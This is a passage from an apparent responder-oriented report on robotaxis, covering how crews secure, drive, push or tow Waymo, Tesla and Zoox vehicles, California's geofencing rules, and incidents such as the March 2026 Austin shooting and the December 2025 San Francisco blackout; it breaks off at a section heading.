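The other companies that answered Senator Markey all keep their remote staff in the United States, but none gave a headcount. Aurora's staff work in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, Tesla's in Austin and Palo Alto, Motional's in Las Vegas, and May Mobility's in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Zoox and Nuro didn't name their cities. May's regular shifts run only from 7:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time, so night dispatchers in cities where it operates need to know in advance who answers outside those hours.

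Distance matters much less for a phone call than for remote driving, because an extra tenth of a second of delay makes no difference to a conversation. Language could matter more at a noisy scene, and Waymo requires its Philippine staff to have upper-intermediate English. California doesn't require remote staff to be in the US, since the DMV accepts foreign driver's licenses for them.

Whether the first person to answer has the authority to release the car matters far more. Neither outlet reported which Waymo team took Banda's call, and he had used a button meant for passengers. If rider support has to transfer a police officer to the Event Response Team, the officer has to wait for both teams to answer.

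The companies could probably measure how quickly they handle responders' calls without much trouble. Motional judges its remote staff partly on how quickly they connect to a car and resolve its request, and Waymo tracks handling time. Those figures cover requests from the cars, but responders also need to know the time until somebody answers their call and the time until that person releases or moves the car.

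## Stopping, securing and moving a single vehicle

A robotaxi stopped in the road may be about to drive off. It makes no engine noise, and a car waiting for a reply from its support centre looks much like one that has shut down. A crew's first job is therefore to make sure the car stays put, and the second is to get it out of the way. These jobs can conflict, because some steps that disable a car also make it harder to move.

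How to stop, secure and move an autonomous vehicle depends on the model. The Texas Department of Public Safety's web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 responder plans from 16 companies. Waymo publishes one guide for its Jaguar I-PACE, another for its newer Ojai, and a separate version for California. Crews can't remember all of these, so they should probably learn the vehicles that run in their own city and carry phone numbers for the rest.

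### A Waymo Jaguar, step by step

Waymo's March 2025 I-PACE guide covers situations ranging from traffic stops to battery fires. The procedure for a car that is only stuck can be summarized in seven steps.

1. Approach from the driver's side and look for a letter P on the instrument display and a red P on the gear control. The car won't drive itself while it is in Park, has its parking brake on, has a door open or has a deployed airbag.
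2. Open a door and leave it open. The gear control and parking brake don't respond to a person's hand in self-driving mode, so a door is the one thing a responder can use to hold the car without Waymo's help. If the doors are locked, ask Waymo to unlock them. Break a window if someone has to get in immediately, or if there is smoke, fire or any sign of the battery heating up.
3. Chock the wheels, because the car can roll even when the software isn't driving.
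4. Look through the windows for passengers, and ask Waymo's staff whether anyone is on board.
5. To drive the car, call the hotline or press one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel, then ask the staff to authorise manual mode. Despite the name, the buttons only start a call. The staff may ask for identification.
6. Try to change gear, or to turn the car on or off. If it responds, it is in manual mode.
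7. Once the car is out of the way, put it in Park and tell Waymo where it is and whether it may drive itself again.

The guide has no checklist for handing a car back. Waymo says its staff may ask police to confirm that a car can continue after a traffic stop. The same confirmation makes sense after any intervention, because the car could otherwise set off while the crew is still working beside it.

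After a crash, the bigger danger may be electricity. An airbag that goes off also disables the motors, but a crew may still need to cut the power. Before doing so, they open the hood, trunk and all the doors, because the trunk latch is electric and stops working without power. Under the hood, they cut a section out of each of two 12-volt cables and cover the ends. Then they lift the rear seat, remove a foam insert, turn the key of the high-voltage disconnect counterclockwise and take it out. They should never cut the orange cables, which carry high voltage.

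A crew that only wants to move the car out of the way should not cut its 12-volt cables. Without that supply, nobody can shift the car out of Park or release its parking brake, so cutting the cables may leave it stuck where it is.

### Vehicles with no steering wheel

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, and its front and rear are identical. It can set off in either direction, so standing behind it is no safer than standing in front. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), green lights on the panels at each end mean that the vehicle is driving itself, and orange, purple or unlit panels mean that it isn't. Zoox still wants crews to confirm this by phone. Only its remote operators or its support workers on site can switch off self-driving mode.

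Getting people out is easier. A button by the door of a Zoox vehicle opens the door when lit green, may reset it with one press when lit amber, and calls Zoox when lit white. If the button fails, the doors on the other side may work. As a last resort, a responder can break the glass, lift an emergency handle 90 degrees and pull the door open from the bottom. The powered doors keep working for about five minutes after a crash.

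Responders cannot cut either the high-voltage or the 12-volt supply in a Zoox car. The car cuts the high voltage within five seconds if an airbag goes off. If none does, the crew depends on Zoox's staff to cut it. The worst case would be a crash that damages the battery and the car's data connection without setting off an airbag, because the crew would have to treat the car as live until a Zoox worker arrived. Zoox says that putting out a battery fire may take up to 40,000 gallons of water, far more than a fire engine carries.

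A Zoox robotaxi that can't move under its own power needs a tow. The tow crew chocks two wheels, straps the suspension arms at one end, puts small wheeled skates under all four tires and winches the vehicle onto a flatbed. The crew needs the skates because even Zoox's on-site team can't release the parking brake. If no Zoox worker is available, a vehicle with push bumpers can move the robotaxi aside, though this may damage the robotaxi's sensors.

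Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but in June 2026 Tesla's *First Responder Information for Robotaxi* had guides only for the Model Y. California's extra duties for vehicles without manual controls don't begin until 2028.

The Model Y keeps its steering wheel, and Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) lets officers use it with the company's permission. If a crew can't reach anyone, Tesla advises them to "cage" the car by placing obstacles in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see them. An open door should make the car park.

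| Task | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell that self-driving mode is off | The gear control responds | Hazard lights flash at double speed, and the screen shows no blue steering wheel | End lights are orange, purple or off |
| Keep it still | Open a door and chock the wheels | Cage it, chock the wheels and open a door | Phone Zoox and chock the wheels |
| Drive it by hand | Yes, once staff authorise it | Yes, once staff have seen a badge on camera | No |
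| Cut the high voltage | Cut the 12-volt cables, then turn the disconnect under the rear seat | Cut a section out of the "first responder loop" and wait two minutes | No method for responders |
| Push it | In an emergency, with sensor damage likely | In Neutral or Tow Mode, for a very short distance | With push bumpers, if no Zoox worker is available |

Hazard lights mean different things on a Waymo and a Tesla, so an officer who has learned one company's signals could easily misread the other's. A Waymo flashes them whenever it is parked or has been stopped for a while. A Tesla flashes them at normal speed while picking up a passenger, with self-driving mode still on, and at double speed once that mode is off.

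### Choosing how to clear the road

A crew on its way to an emergency should first check whether it can drive around the car. If there is room, this takes seconds and the crew doesn't need permission. But the car will still be there for the next crew, so somebody should report it.

If there is no way round, one person should phone the company while another tries hand signals. Waymo says its cars respond to the usual instructions from responders, but in Austin several minutes of signalling failed to move a line of them. One or two attempts are probably enough. The person signalling should stay out of the car's path, because the signals will sometimes fail.

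Remote staff may be able to get the car moving. This works best with Tesla, whose staff can drive the car a short distance and whose guide puts this option first. Other companies' software may prevent the car from moving, so it is worth asking for the controls in the same call.

If an officer is present and the car has a steering wheel, driving it is usually the best choice. Tesla will release the controls only to someone in uniform who holds a badge or official ID up to the camera on the door pillar. It warns that anyone new to the car should look over the controls before driving. Nobody can drive the car if its airbags have gone off. Before the car is driven, the officer should tell any passengers what is happening or, if it's safe, let them out.

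Pushing is cruder but may be faster. A Tesla's rear motor generates electricity when the wheels turn, so pushing the car in the wrong mode can overheat the motor and, if electrical parts are exposed, give someone a shock. Tesla's staff should first put the car in Neutral or Tow Mode. In Tow Mode, it can be pushed less than 30 feet at under 3 mph. Thirty feet is more than two lane widths, which is enough for most purposes. If the car rolls faster than 5 mph, Tow Mode cancels and the parking brake comes on.

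| Choice | Likely time | Main risk | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | Seconds, if there is room | A longer route, and the next crew meets the same car | None needed |
| Direct it by hand | Seconds to try, but minutes wasted in Austin | The car moves towards the person signalling | Ordinary powers to direct traffic |
| Wait for remote staff to move it | Under a minute to several minutes | It may never work | California operators must follow responders' instructions |
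| Drive it | About 90 seconds in Austin, three and a half minutes in Dallas | A crash at unfamiliar controls, perhaps with a passenger aboard | A right of access for California police and firefighters in an emergency; elsewhere, usually the company's permission |
| Push it | Perhaps a minute with a suitable vehicle on hand | Broken sensors, an overheated motor or injury | Ordinary powers to clear an obstruction, which vary by state |
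| Tow it, or wait for the company's roadside crew | Often more than ten minutes | The truck gets stuck in the same traffic | As for pushing, or the company's consent |

There are no published timings for pushing, so that figure is a guess. The other figures come from a handful of incidents and could be quite wrong for a different city or company.

Pushing the car seems justified when a life may depend on clearing the road and the company hasn't answered or can't release it, provided that the battery looks undamaged. Under Waymo's guide, responders who can't reach the company in an emergency should use "appropriate means" to clear the roadway, even though this will probably damage the sensors.

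### Austin, March 1, 2026

The car that blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting is the best-documented case of an officer taking the wheel, because a bystander filmed nearly all of it. The table combines the ambulance service's timeline, reported by The Austin Chronicle, with Axios' account of the video.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:58 a.m. | The first 911 call comes in |
| About 2:06 a.m. | A Waymo stops in the middle of Nueces Street and blocks an ambulance |
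| Start of the video | The car is sideways in the road, and bystanders are shouting at it to go |
| 30 seconds in | A police officer arrives and contacts Waymo |
| About one minute in | He gets into the front seat |
| Just under two minutes in | He has taken the car out of self-driving mode and driven it into a parking garage |

Waymo said the car was making a U-turn because it had found the road blocked. An early Axios report, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, says the car inched forward as the police cruiser pulled up, so it hadn't shut down. The same report says the officer talked to Waymo through the car's speakers, while the later one says he scanned the QR code with his phone, and he may have done both.

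Published figures for the length of the blockage differ. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it at about a minute, while Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported that the officer took about two minutes to move the car. Most of the difference is probably due to when each source starts counting. Waymo's longer total would mean that the car had been stopped for about a minute before the filming began.

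Under Waymo's procedure, unlocking the doors and authorising manual mode are separate steps, so a responder may have to wait twice. Responders might save some of that time by asking for both at the start of the call. The company might also save time by requiring staff to prepare manual mode while they unlock the doors. Outsiders can't tell what caused the wait in Austin. According to Texas Public Radio, Waymo gave officials a confidential account and promised to improve its emergency procedures.

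The ambulance service's spokesperson, Captain Christa Stedman, said the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access, without "a significant impact to patient care". The service's chief, Robert Luckritz, said he didn't believe the blockage had affected patient outcomes. He noted that more than 20 of the service's units had responded, the first in under a minute, The Dallas Express reported.

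That's a credible judgement from people with no obvious reason to protect Waymo, but it depends on how many other ambulances there were. The car blocked the street about eight minutes after the first call, when medics had already been with the victims for several minutes. On an ordinary night, a single ambulance might be answering a cardiac arrest call, and a detour of the same length could matter much more. The service doesn't seem to have published how much time the rerouted ambulance lost.

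The incident also took up a police officer's time during a mass shooting. Five council members wrote to Waymo that it was "unacceptable" for emergency personnel to have to leave their vehicles to move a car, Fox 7 Austin reported. Their objection holds even if no patient was worse off.

### Other cars that police have driven

TechCrunch found at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had driven Waymo cars by hand, including the one in Austin. Another, the grass fire near Redwood City in August 2025, shows why a person sometimes has to drive.

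An officer drove a Waymo off Interstate 280 on August 30 after a fire closed the highway in both directions, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. The fire started beside the highway just before 5 p.m. and jumped across it. Highway Patrol officers began sending stranded drivers the wrong way along the freeway to the previous exit. The Waymo, which had one passenger in the back, tried to keep going south, pulled onto the shoulder and then had to reverse as the cars ahead turned round. The officer called Waymo, which authorised him to take the wheel, and he drove the car to a park-and-ride lot.

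Driving the wrong way on the freeway was right in this case only because officers had closed the road and were escorting the traffic. The officer could have told remote staff this, but the software might still have rejected the route, as it should in almost any other situation. Letting the officer drive avoided that problem.

Senator Cortese's office says this rescue took half an hour, but the Almanac doesn't say how long any part of it took. The officer had to reach Waymo, get into the car and drive it against the normal direction of traffic, so he may have spent much less than 30 minutes waiting for permission. The figure suggests that a handover can be slow, but it doesn't measure Waymo's response time.

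Bender, in *Waymo self-driving car interrupts Harris' motorcade in San Francisco*, reported that a Waymo failed to complete a U-turn on California Street in 2024 and stopped Vice President Kamala Harris's motorcade. Police who were already nearby drove the car away. The Austin case also involved a U-turn, and the Dallas case involved a three-point turn. Three cases don't establish a pattern, but responders may want to be especially wary of a robotaxi that starts to turn round in a narrow street, because a car that stops halfway through a turn blocks more of the road than one that stops in its lane.

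### The right to use the controls

In most states, police officers rely on the company's permission to drive a robotaxi. Since July 2026, California has given police and firefighters the right to use a vehicle's override system in an emergency. This access must let them immobilise the vehicle completely or move it as the emergency requires.

But the rule applies only to vehicles that have such a system, and it doesn't require operators to fit one. A Zoox has no steering wheel, and its guide describes no way for responders to switch off self-driving mode, so the company could fairly argue that the duty doesn't apply to it. Zoox would still have to answer its emergency line, but the crew couldn't move the vehicle without the company's help.

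The meaning of "access" is also unclear. Both Waymo and Tesla make an officer contact the company before the controls will work. An operator could call this access with a quick security check, while an officer could argue that he doesn't have access to a control if he needs someone else's permission to use it. The law sets no deadline for granting access, so the dispute may not be settled until a long delay causes serious harm. The officer's argument seems stronger when the call fails, because the rule is meant to let somebody at the scene act.

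Heavy trucks are exempt from the override duty and the rule on voice links. The override exemption is strange because a truck is harder to push aside than a car and blocks more of the road. California's vehicle department may write separate rules for trucks after consulting the Highway Patrol. The override duty also doesn't apply when a human operator is in the vehicle, which makes sense as long as that person is awake and willing to drive.

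### If the crew damages the car

The same California law contains no rule on who pays if a responder breaks a window, ruins a sensor or hits something while driving the car. There also seem to be no reported cases of an operator billing a crew for such damage.

The companies' guides would help a crew defend itself against a claim for damage. Waymo tells responders to break a window if they need to get in immediately, and both Waymo and Zoox accept that pushing a vehicle in an emergency may damage its sensors. Either company would find it awkward to demand money from a fire department that had followed its instructions, but neither promises in its guide not to. Tesla is more guarded and disclaims responsibility for any damage caused by or during transport of its car, including damage from the dollies or skates used to load it.

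Without a specific rule, a dispute would probably depend on the state's ordinary law on negligence and public employees' immunity. An officer who called the company, got no answer and pushed an empty car away from a fire station should have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the officer smashed a window when there was no emergency and the call was just taking too long.

The larger risk is a crash while the officer is driving. The company's software is no longer controlling the car, so an injured cyclist might well sue the city rather than the operator. The city could respond that its officer was driving only because the robotaxi had failed, and a court might divide the blame. Any passenger in the car could also be hurt and sue.

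Departments can reduce this risk fairly easily. The officer should drive only as far as necessary, and note the time of the call, the name of the employee who released the car and any damage it already had. The car's cameras may have recorded what happened, so the department should promptly ask the operator to keep the footage. Better still, the department and the operator could agree in writing before the next emergency that the operator won't claim for damage to its vehicle when a crew acts in good faith to clear the way.

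## Keeping vehicles away from an emergency scene

Keeping robotaxis away from an emergency scene spares crews from having to unlock, drive or push them. A car can recognise a scene from lights, sirens, flares, cones, tape or an officer's hand signals, and stay out. An official can also tell the operator to keep its whole fleet out of an area. Officials in Atlanta and Austin rely on companies to do this when asked, and California law has required it since July 1, 2026. The law's term for the order is "emergency geofencing message" (a geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map).

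### What the cars fail to recognise

Waymo says its cars follow responders' hand signals. Lieutenant William White, who runs highway enforcement for the Austin police, says they often don't, despite what the company told responders, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. He told a city council meeting in April 2026 that the cars obey traffic lights more than they obey officers, The Austin Chronicle reported. This is a serious weakness because police usually direct traffic by hand when the lights are out or would send people the wrong way.

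White was describing his officers' experience, and nobody seems to have measured how often the signals fail. Austin's public tally of 248 incidents since 2023 includes cars that ignored police directions, but it mixes them with collisions, near misses and stalled cars. Nobody has independently verified the reports behind the tally.

In a December letter to the state DMV, SFMTA (2025) wrote that San Francisco motorcycle and traffic officers frequently see driverless cars pull around them as they try to close a lane or a road. The agency admitted that this is hard to document. The problem is worse during motorcades. Officers clear the route with shouts, whistles and gestures, but police have found that they need to stop a motorcycle directly in front of each driverless car to hold it there. This leaves an officer stationary on a route where standing still is dangerous.

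Austin mostly complains about cars that freeze, while San Francisco mostly complains about cars that keep going. Making the cars more cautious might help in San Francisco but make things worse in Austin. Both cities need cars that can detect whether an officer wants them to stop or keep moving.

The Atlanta police procedure for Waymo cars warns that they "may not be able to recognize crime scene tape across the roadway", according to Axios (2026). Under the procedure, officers who close a road for a significant time because of a crash should ask for a geofence or park a patrol car where it will keep the robotaxis out.

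Axios reported on the procedure after a Waymo drove into a closed area near a crime scene on Atlanta's Cheshire Bridge Road in February 2026. The most detailed account is Rallies' *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*, a machine-written summary that should be treated with caution. According to it, on February 17 the car, with a passenger inside, drove past several marked police vehicles and stopped in the middle of a standoff. An officer took it out of self-driving mode, and Waymo's roadside crew collected it. If that's right, parked patrol cars keep robotaxis out only if they leave no gap to drive through.

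It isn't clear how Waymo explains the Atlanta incident, but the company did explain a similar one in Los Angeles in late November 2025. Police were arresting a suspect at about 3:40 a.m. after chasing a stolen car when a Waymo with a passenger drove through the scene. A company spokesperson said the car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an unblocked area where other traffic was moving (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025, *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*). The car was there for about 15 seconds and didn't affect the arrest, according to *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene* (2025).

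Waymo's explanation is plausible, and it shows that recognising a roadblock isn't always enough to keep a car away from an emergency. The car seems to have detected the roadblock and found another route, as it should at roadworks. A human driver might have guessed from the patrol cars that the next street should be avoided too. An order to avoid the area would have given the car information it couldn't infer from the one blocked street.

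People also drive into crime scenes. In April 2026 a Waymo test car driven by a human broke through police tape at the scene of a double stabbing in Harlesden, London, and narrowly missed a police car, according to the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026).

The Live in the Future blog post *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* says that Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into a fire scene. The post appears to place the Dallas gas explosion in Los Angeles, so its account of the recall needs confirming. If that account is correct, at least one recall that summer concerned an emergency scene.

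NHTSA criticised how the whole industry's vehicles recognise emergency scenes that month, but California's new rules don't test this. The DMV had planned more detailed requirements for recognising emergency vehicles. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that companies objected to having to identify every variation of these vehicles used by every agency, and that the DMV agreed. Operators now certify that their vehicles are designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles and first responders. This is sensible, since a car needs to get out of the way of a fire engine whatever its colour. But San Francisco also seems right to object that every applicant will say its cars are designed to do this, and that a certificate doesn't show how often they succeed.

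### How to order a fleet out of an area

The procedure is in Section 38751(d) of California's Vehicle Code, the same section that sets the 30-second rule for phone calls. An agency that wants to use it should start well before an emergency.

1. Notify each operator that you wish to send geofencing messages. The operator then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply everything you need to send them and everything it needs to receive and act on them.
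2. When an emergency happens, identify the location. A street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description will do, sent by any commonly available means of communication.
3. State how long the order lasts, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
4. The operator has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
5. If the emergency outlasts the order, extend it. Otherwise it lapses by itself.

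The law lets any emergency response official send a geofencing message and doesn't expressly require the official's agency to enrol first. An officer from an agency that never enrolled could therefore try giving the message over the operator's emergency phone line, though the operator may be less prepared to act on it. The geofencing duty also covers heavy trucks, unlike the rules on voice links and override systems.

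The law doesn't require a message to say how big the area is. If an official names only an intersection, the operator has to decide how far away its cars should stay. Austin had this problem in March 2026, without any such law. City staff expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency, but on the night of the shooting Waymo's geofence came late and was "significantly smaller", an ambulance commander told the council. A message should give a radius or name the boundary streets.

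A usable message might read: "Building fire at Fifth and Main. All driverless vehicles stay at least 1,000 feet away until 3:30 p.m. Confirm by reply." It's worth requesting the confirmation because the law doesn't require the operator to send one.

The two-minute rule probably doesn't cover parades and motorcades, because they aren't sudden or unexpected. Police can still ask operators in advance to keep their cars away.

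### What the two-minute limit doesn't guarantee

The two-minute limit applies to the operator's instruction to its cars. The law sets no time by which a car has to be gone, although FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reported that a company must make its car detour or exit within two minutes. The California DMV's announcement is also a little stronger than the rules. It says that cars already inside "must exit", whereas the rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require the operator to "issue direction" to its fleet.

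A car can travel a long way before that direction is due.

| Steady speed | Distance covered in two minutes | Time from the edge of a 1,000-foot zone to its centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1,760 feet (0.5 km) | 68 seconds |
| 25 mph | 4,400 feet (1.3 km) | 27 seconds |
| 35 mph | 6,160 feet (1.9 km) | 19 seconds |

At 25 mph, a robotaxi could enter the zone, drive past the fire and leave on the far side in 55 seconds, and its operator would still have more than a minute to comply. Cars stop at lights, so an average of 10 mph may be more realistic downtown. Even at that speed, a car a quarter of a mile away when the official sends the message could reach the scene before the operator has to act. Operators can pass the order on sooner than required, and a largely automatic system could presumably do it in seconds.

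The order is therefore most useful when it goes out early. In Austin, the first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. and the Waymo blocked the ambulance about eight minutes later. If California's rule had applied there, an order sent at 2:01 would have had to reach the fleet by 2:03, which might have kept the car off the street if the order covered a large enough area. But at 2:01 everyone was busy with the shooting, so dispatch centres should probably send the order routinely for certain calls, such as explosions, large fires and shootings, without waiting for somebody at the scene to ask.

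The geofencing duties are enforced indirectly. Operators must certify compliance with the rules on the phone line, the voice link and the override system to renew their permits, but this requirement doesn't cover geofencing. The DMV has partly filled that gap by requiring applicants for driverless testing permits to certify compliance with the geofencing duties too. It also says that an operator whose cars violate an order may face a restriction or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

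### Cars already inside the area

Ordering a driverless car to leave an emergency scene can be dangerous when the car is already next to the crew. San Francisco firefighters recently responded to an overturned car near a freeway on-ramp, with injured people inside, and found five or six driverless cars lined up close to it. Any movement by those cars could have hurt the patients or the crew. Firefighters couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers against them, according to SFMTA's letter.

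Other cars enter an emergency scene and then can't leave. San Francisco described an incident in which driverless cars came too close to a scene and their operator then said they couldn't move because responders or their equipment were too close to them. In Austin in October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Ordinary traffic can also trap cars, and a geofence can't free them. Live in the Future describes about a dozen Waymos that sat for hours in gridlock near the Golden Gate Bridge after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, until some ran out of battery.

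Officials can avoid some of this by splitting the order. They can use the message to tell the fleet to stay out, and call the emergency line to tell the operator to hold the cars beside the crew until an officer can guide each one away. The geofencing clause covers only leaving or avoiding an area, but California operators must also follow first responders' instructions, so the combination should be allowed.

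### Too large, or too long

Enlarging the zone to be safe can displace many more cars, because doubling the radius quadruples the area. If Waymo's 1,200 or so San Francisco cars were spread evenly over the city's 47 square miles, a zone with a 1,000-foot radius would contain about three of them, and one with a one-mile radius about 80. Those 80 cars would probably move onto the streets that ambulances are using. Some would have passengers, who might end up walking home through the emergency. During a wildfire, an order that covers a whole neighbourhood could also stop robotaxis from collecting people who have no other way out.

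The DMV's first draft would have kept an area closed until the agency that requested the closure lifted it. In a June letter, SFMTA (2025) objected that this would give dispatchers and crews another task at the end of every emergency. The DMV instead followed the law's wording, under which the order expires unless an official extends it.

Letting orders expire automatically was probably the right choice. When a dispatcher forgets to lift an order, only passengers complain at first, so under the draft many areas could have stayed closed for days. But a dispatcher may also forget to extend an order, and then the cars return while hoses are still in the street. An automatic reminder ten minutes before an order ends would prevent most of these lapses. Since the law doesn't explain how to cancel an order early, it also makes sense to start with a short period, perhaps 30 or 60 minutes, and extend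 it as needed.

### False orders and several companies

The law doesn't specify how an operator should check that a message is real, and two minutes is very little time to phone a dispatch centre. If an ordinary email will do, somebody could forge one and turn every robotaxi away from a stadium or an airport. The harm would mostly be inconvenience, since a forged order only moves cars and doesn't give anyone control of them.

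Operators should therefore obey an order first and verify it afterwards. If an order looks implausible, for example because it covers half a city for a week, it may be worth phoning the agency before complying in full. Most forgeries should be easy to catch if the agency and the operator use the six-week set-up period to agree on a sending address and a callback number. They could also send a test message to see how long the operator actually takes to respond.

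A city with several fleets has to contact every operator. If a dispatcher phoned six operators and each call took a minute, the last would get the order after six minutes and have two more minutes to pass it on. In Austin, the ambulance was blocked before eight minutes had passed.

One message to a group address would avoid this, and the law's wording seems to allow it. But during enrolment, each company may ask agencies to use its own web form or app. Agencies should refuse, because a separate app for each company hardly fits the law's description of a message sent by "commonly available communication methods".

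### Use since July 2026

About three weeks after the law took effect, Live in the Future wrote that no official had yet sent a geofencing message under it. The blog didn't explain the basis for this claim, but it is believable because an agency that gave notice on July 1 might not have received the information it needed until mid-August.

It is unclear how often agencies have used the power since then or how quickly the cars left. The law doesn't require officials or operators to publish the messages, and the state's new immobilisation reports cover cars that got stuck, so they would omit a car that kept driving despite an order. San Francisco had suggested in June 2025 that the DMV regularly discuss with cities how well companies respond to the messages. An agency can keep its own record of when it sent each message, when the operator confirmed it and when the last robotaxi left.

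## When a whole fleet stops at once

In a fleetwide failure, one fault or event disables many of an operator's cars at once, and they all need help from the same few street crews and company staff. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city.

### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility, owns the substation. Most of the times given below come from Waymo's filing to the state utilities commission (Waymo, 2026) and the city's reply two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

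| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals |
| 1:04 p.m. | A fire starts at PG&E's Mission Substation |
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation, where the first crew finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers, and Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
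| About 5 p.m. | Cars' requests for remote help far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and tell robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck robotaxis |
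| Sunday afternoon | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |
| Tuesday, 4:31 a.m. | PG&E reconnects the last customers |

The first signals went dark an hour before the fire. That weekend, KQED reported that some customers had lost power much earlier on Saturday, so the fire may not have caused every outage.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it's safe to cross, and waits for the answer. These requests caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., they started arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at junctions waiting. Waymo hasn't explained why the surge came so late. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have lowered the cars' confidence in what they detected.

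Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better than a loss of contact with the support centres, which outside experts first suspected, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The blackout also took down mobile networks, but a car needs a connection to send a request, and nearly all the stopped cars later drove on by themselves. Some cars may also have lost their connection, though Waymo doesn't seem to have published a figure.

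After suspending service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The streets took much longer to clear. Cars returning to a depot still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, so recalling a fleet too quickly can lengthen the queue for remote help. Parking each car in the nearest legal space is probably the better first step.

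### Delays to ambulances, fire crews and buses

San Francisco found three cases in its fire dispatch records in which Waymo cars had got in the way. In the worst, an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. reached its destination 40 minutes late, a delay twice as long as the longest stop in the fire department's 2023 file. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when the company's field team would arrive. The city hasn't said what was wrong with the patient, whether the delay did any harm, or why the ambulance couldn't take another route.

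At the Grant Avenue fire, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. By then, 21 minutes had passed since the city first told operators to keep their cars away. At the substation, the first crew had to move a Waymo to make room for other fire engines.

Waymo cars also blocked seven of the city's Muni transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city thinks transit staff were too busy to record many other such cases.

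Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged nearly three and a half minutes each, which suggests that delays were a general problem and the long call was an extreme case. Meanwhile, 911 operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

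Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", but its hotline had failed before. On June 8, 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

A hotline to the company running the cars works better than relying on the mayor to phone. In a mass stall, a dispatch centre should probably assign one person to deal with the company. That person can keep a single line open and list the stuck cars in order of urgency, starting with any that are blocking an ambulance. If a dozen dispatchers call separately, they all join the same queue, and the company can't tell which car is most urgent.

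### How many cars got stuck

The most quoted figure from the blackout, 1,593, is the number of times Waymo's robotaxis stopped, but many people have misread it as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA used a similar figure in its summary of a city hearing. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, and 829 of them spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. Those 829 cars averaged almost two stops each, though some probably stopped many times and others not at all.

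The state utilities commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can be sure the car needed help. It also says that some of the 1,593 stops were ordinary waits in traffic, which seems likely in a gridlocked city. Waymo hasn't published a count from a normal Saturday, which would show how many. As a rough comparison, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on December 20, compared with six the Saturday before.

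Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for each long stop. This supports Waymo's claim that its cars could usually handle a dark junction. The ratio is a much weaker guide to the effect on traffic, because one car waiting in the middle of a junction can hold up everyone behind it.

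More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that responders moved two more cars. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so not every retrieval cleared a blocked lane.

The city documented at least four cases in which responders moved cars, twice as many as Waymo knew of. An officer normally needs Waymo's help to drive one of its cars, so the company should know of every time that happened. The city may also have counted cars that responders pushed or waved out of the way.

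California's new immobilisation reports would leave out most of these stops, because the cars drove off by themselves. If the same blackout happened today, Waymo would report at most about 64 of the 1,593 stops to the DMV. The utilities commission receives data on the others, but operators claim it is confidential, and San Francisco can't see where the cars stopped or for how long.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

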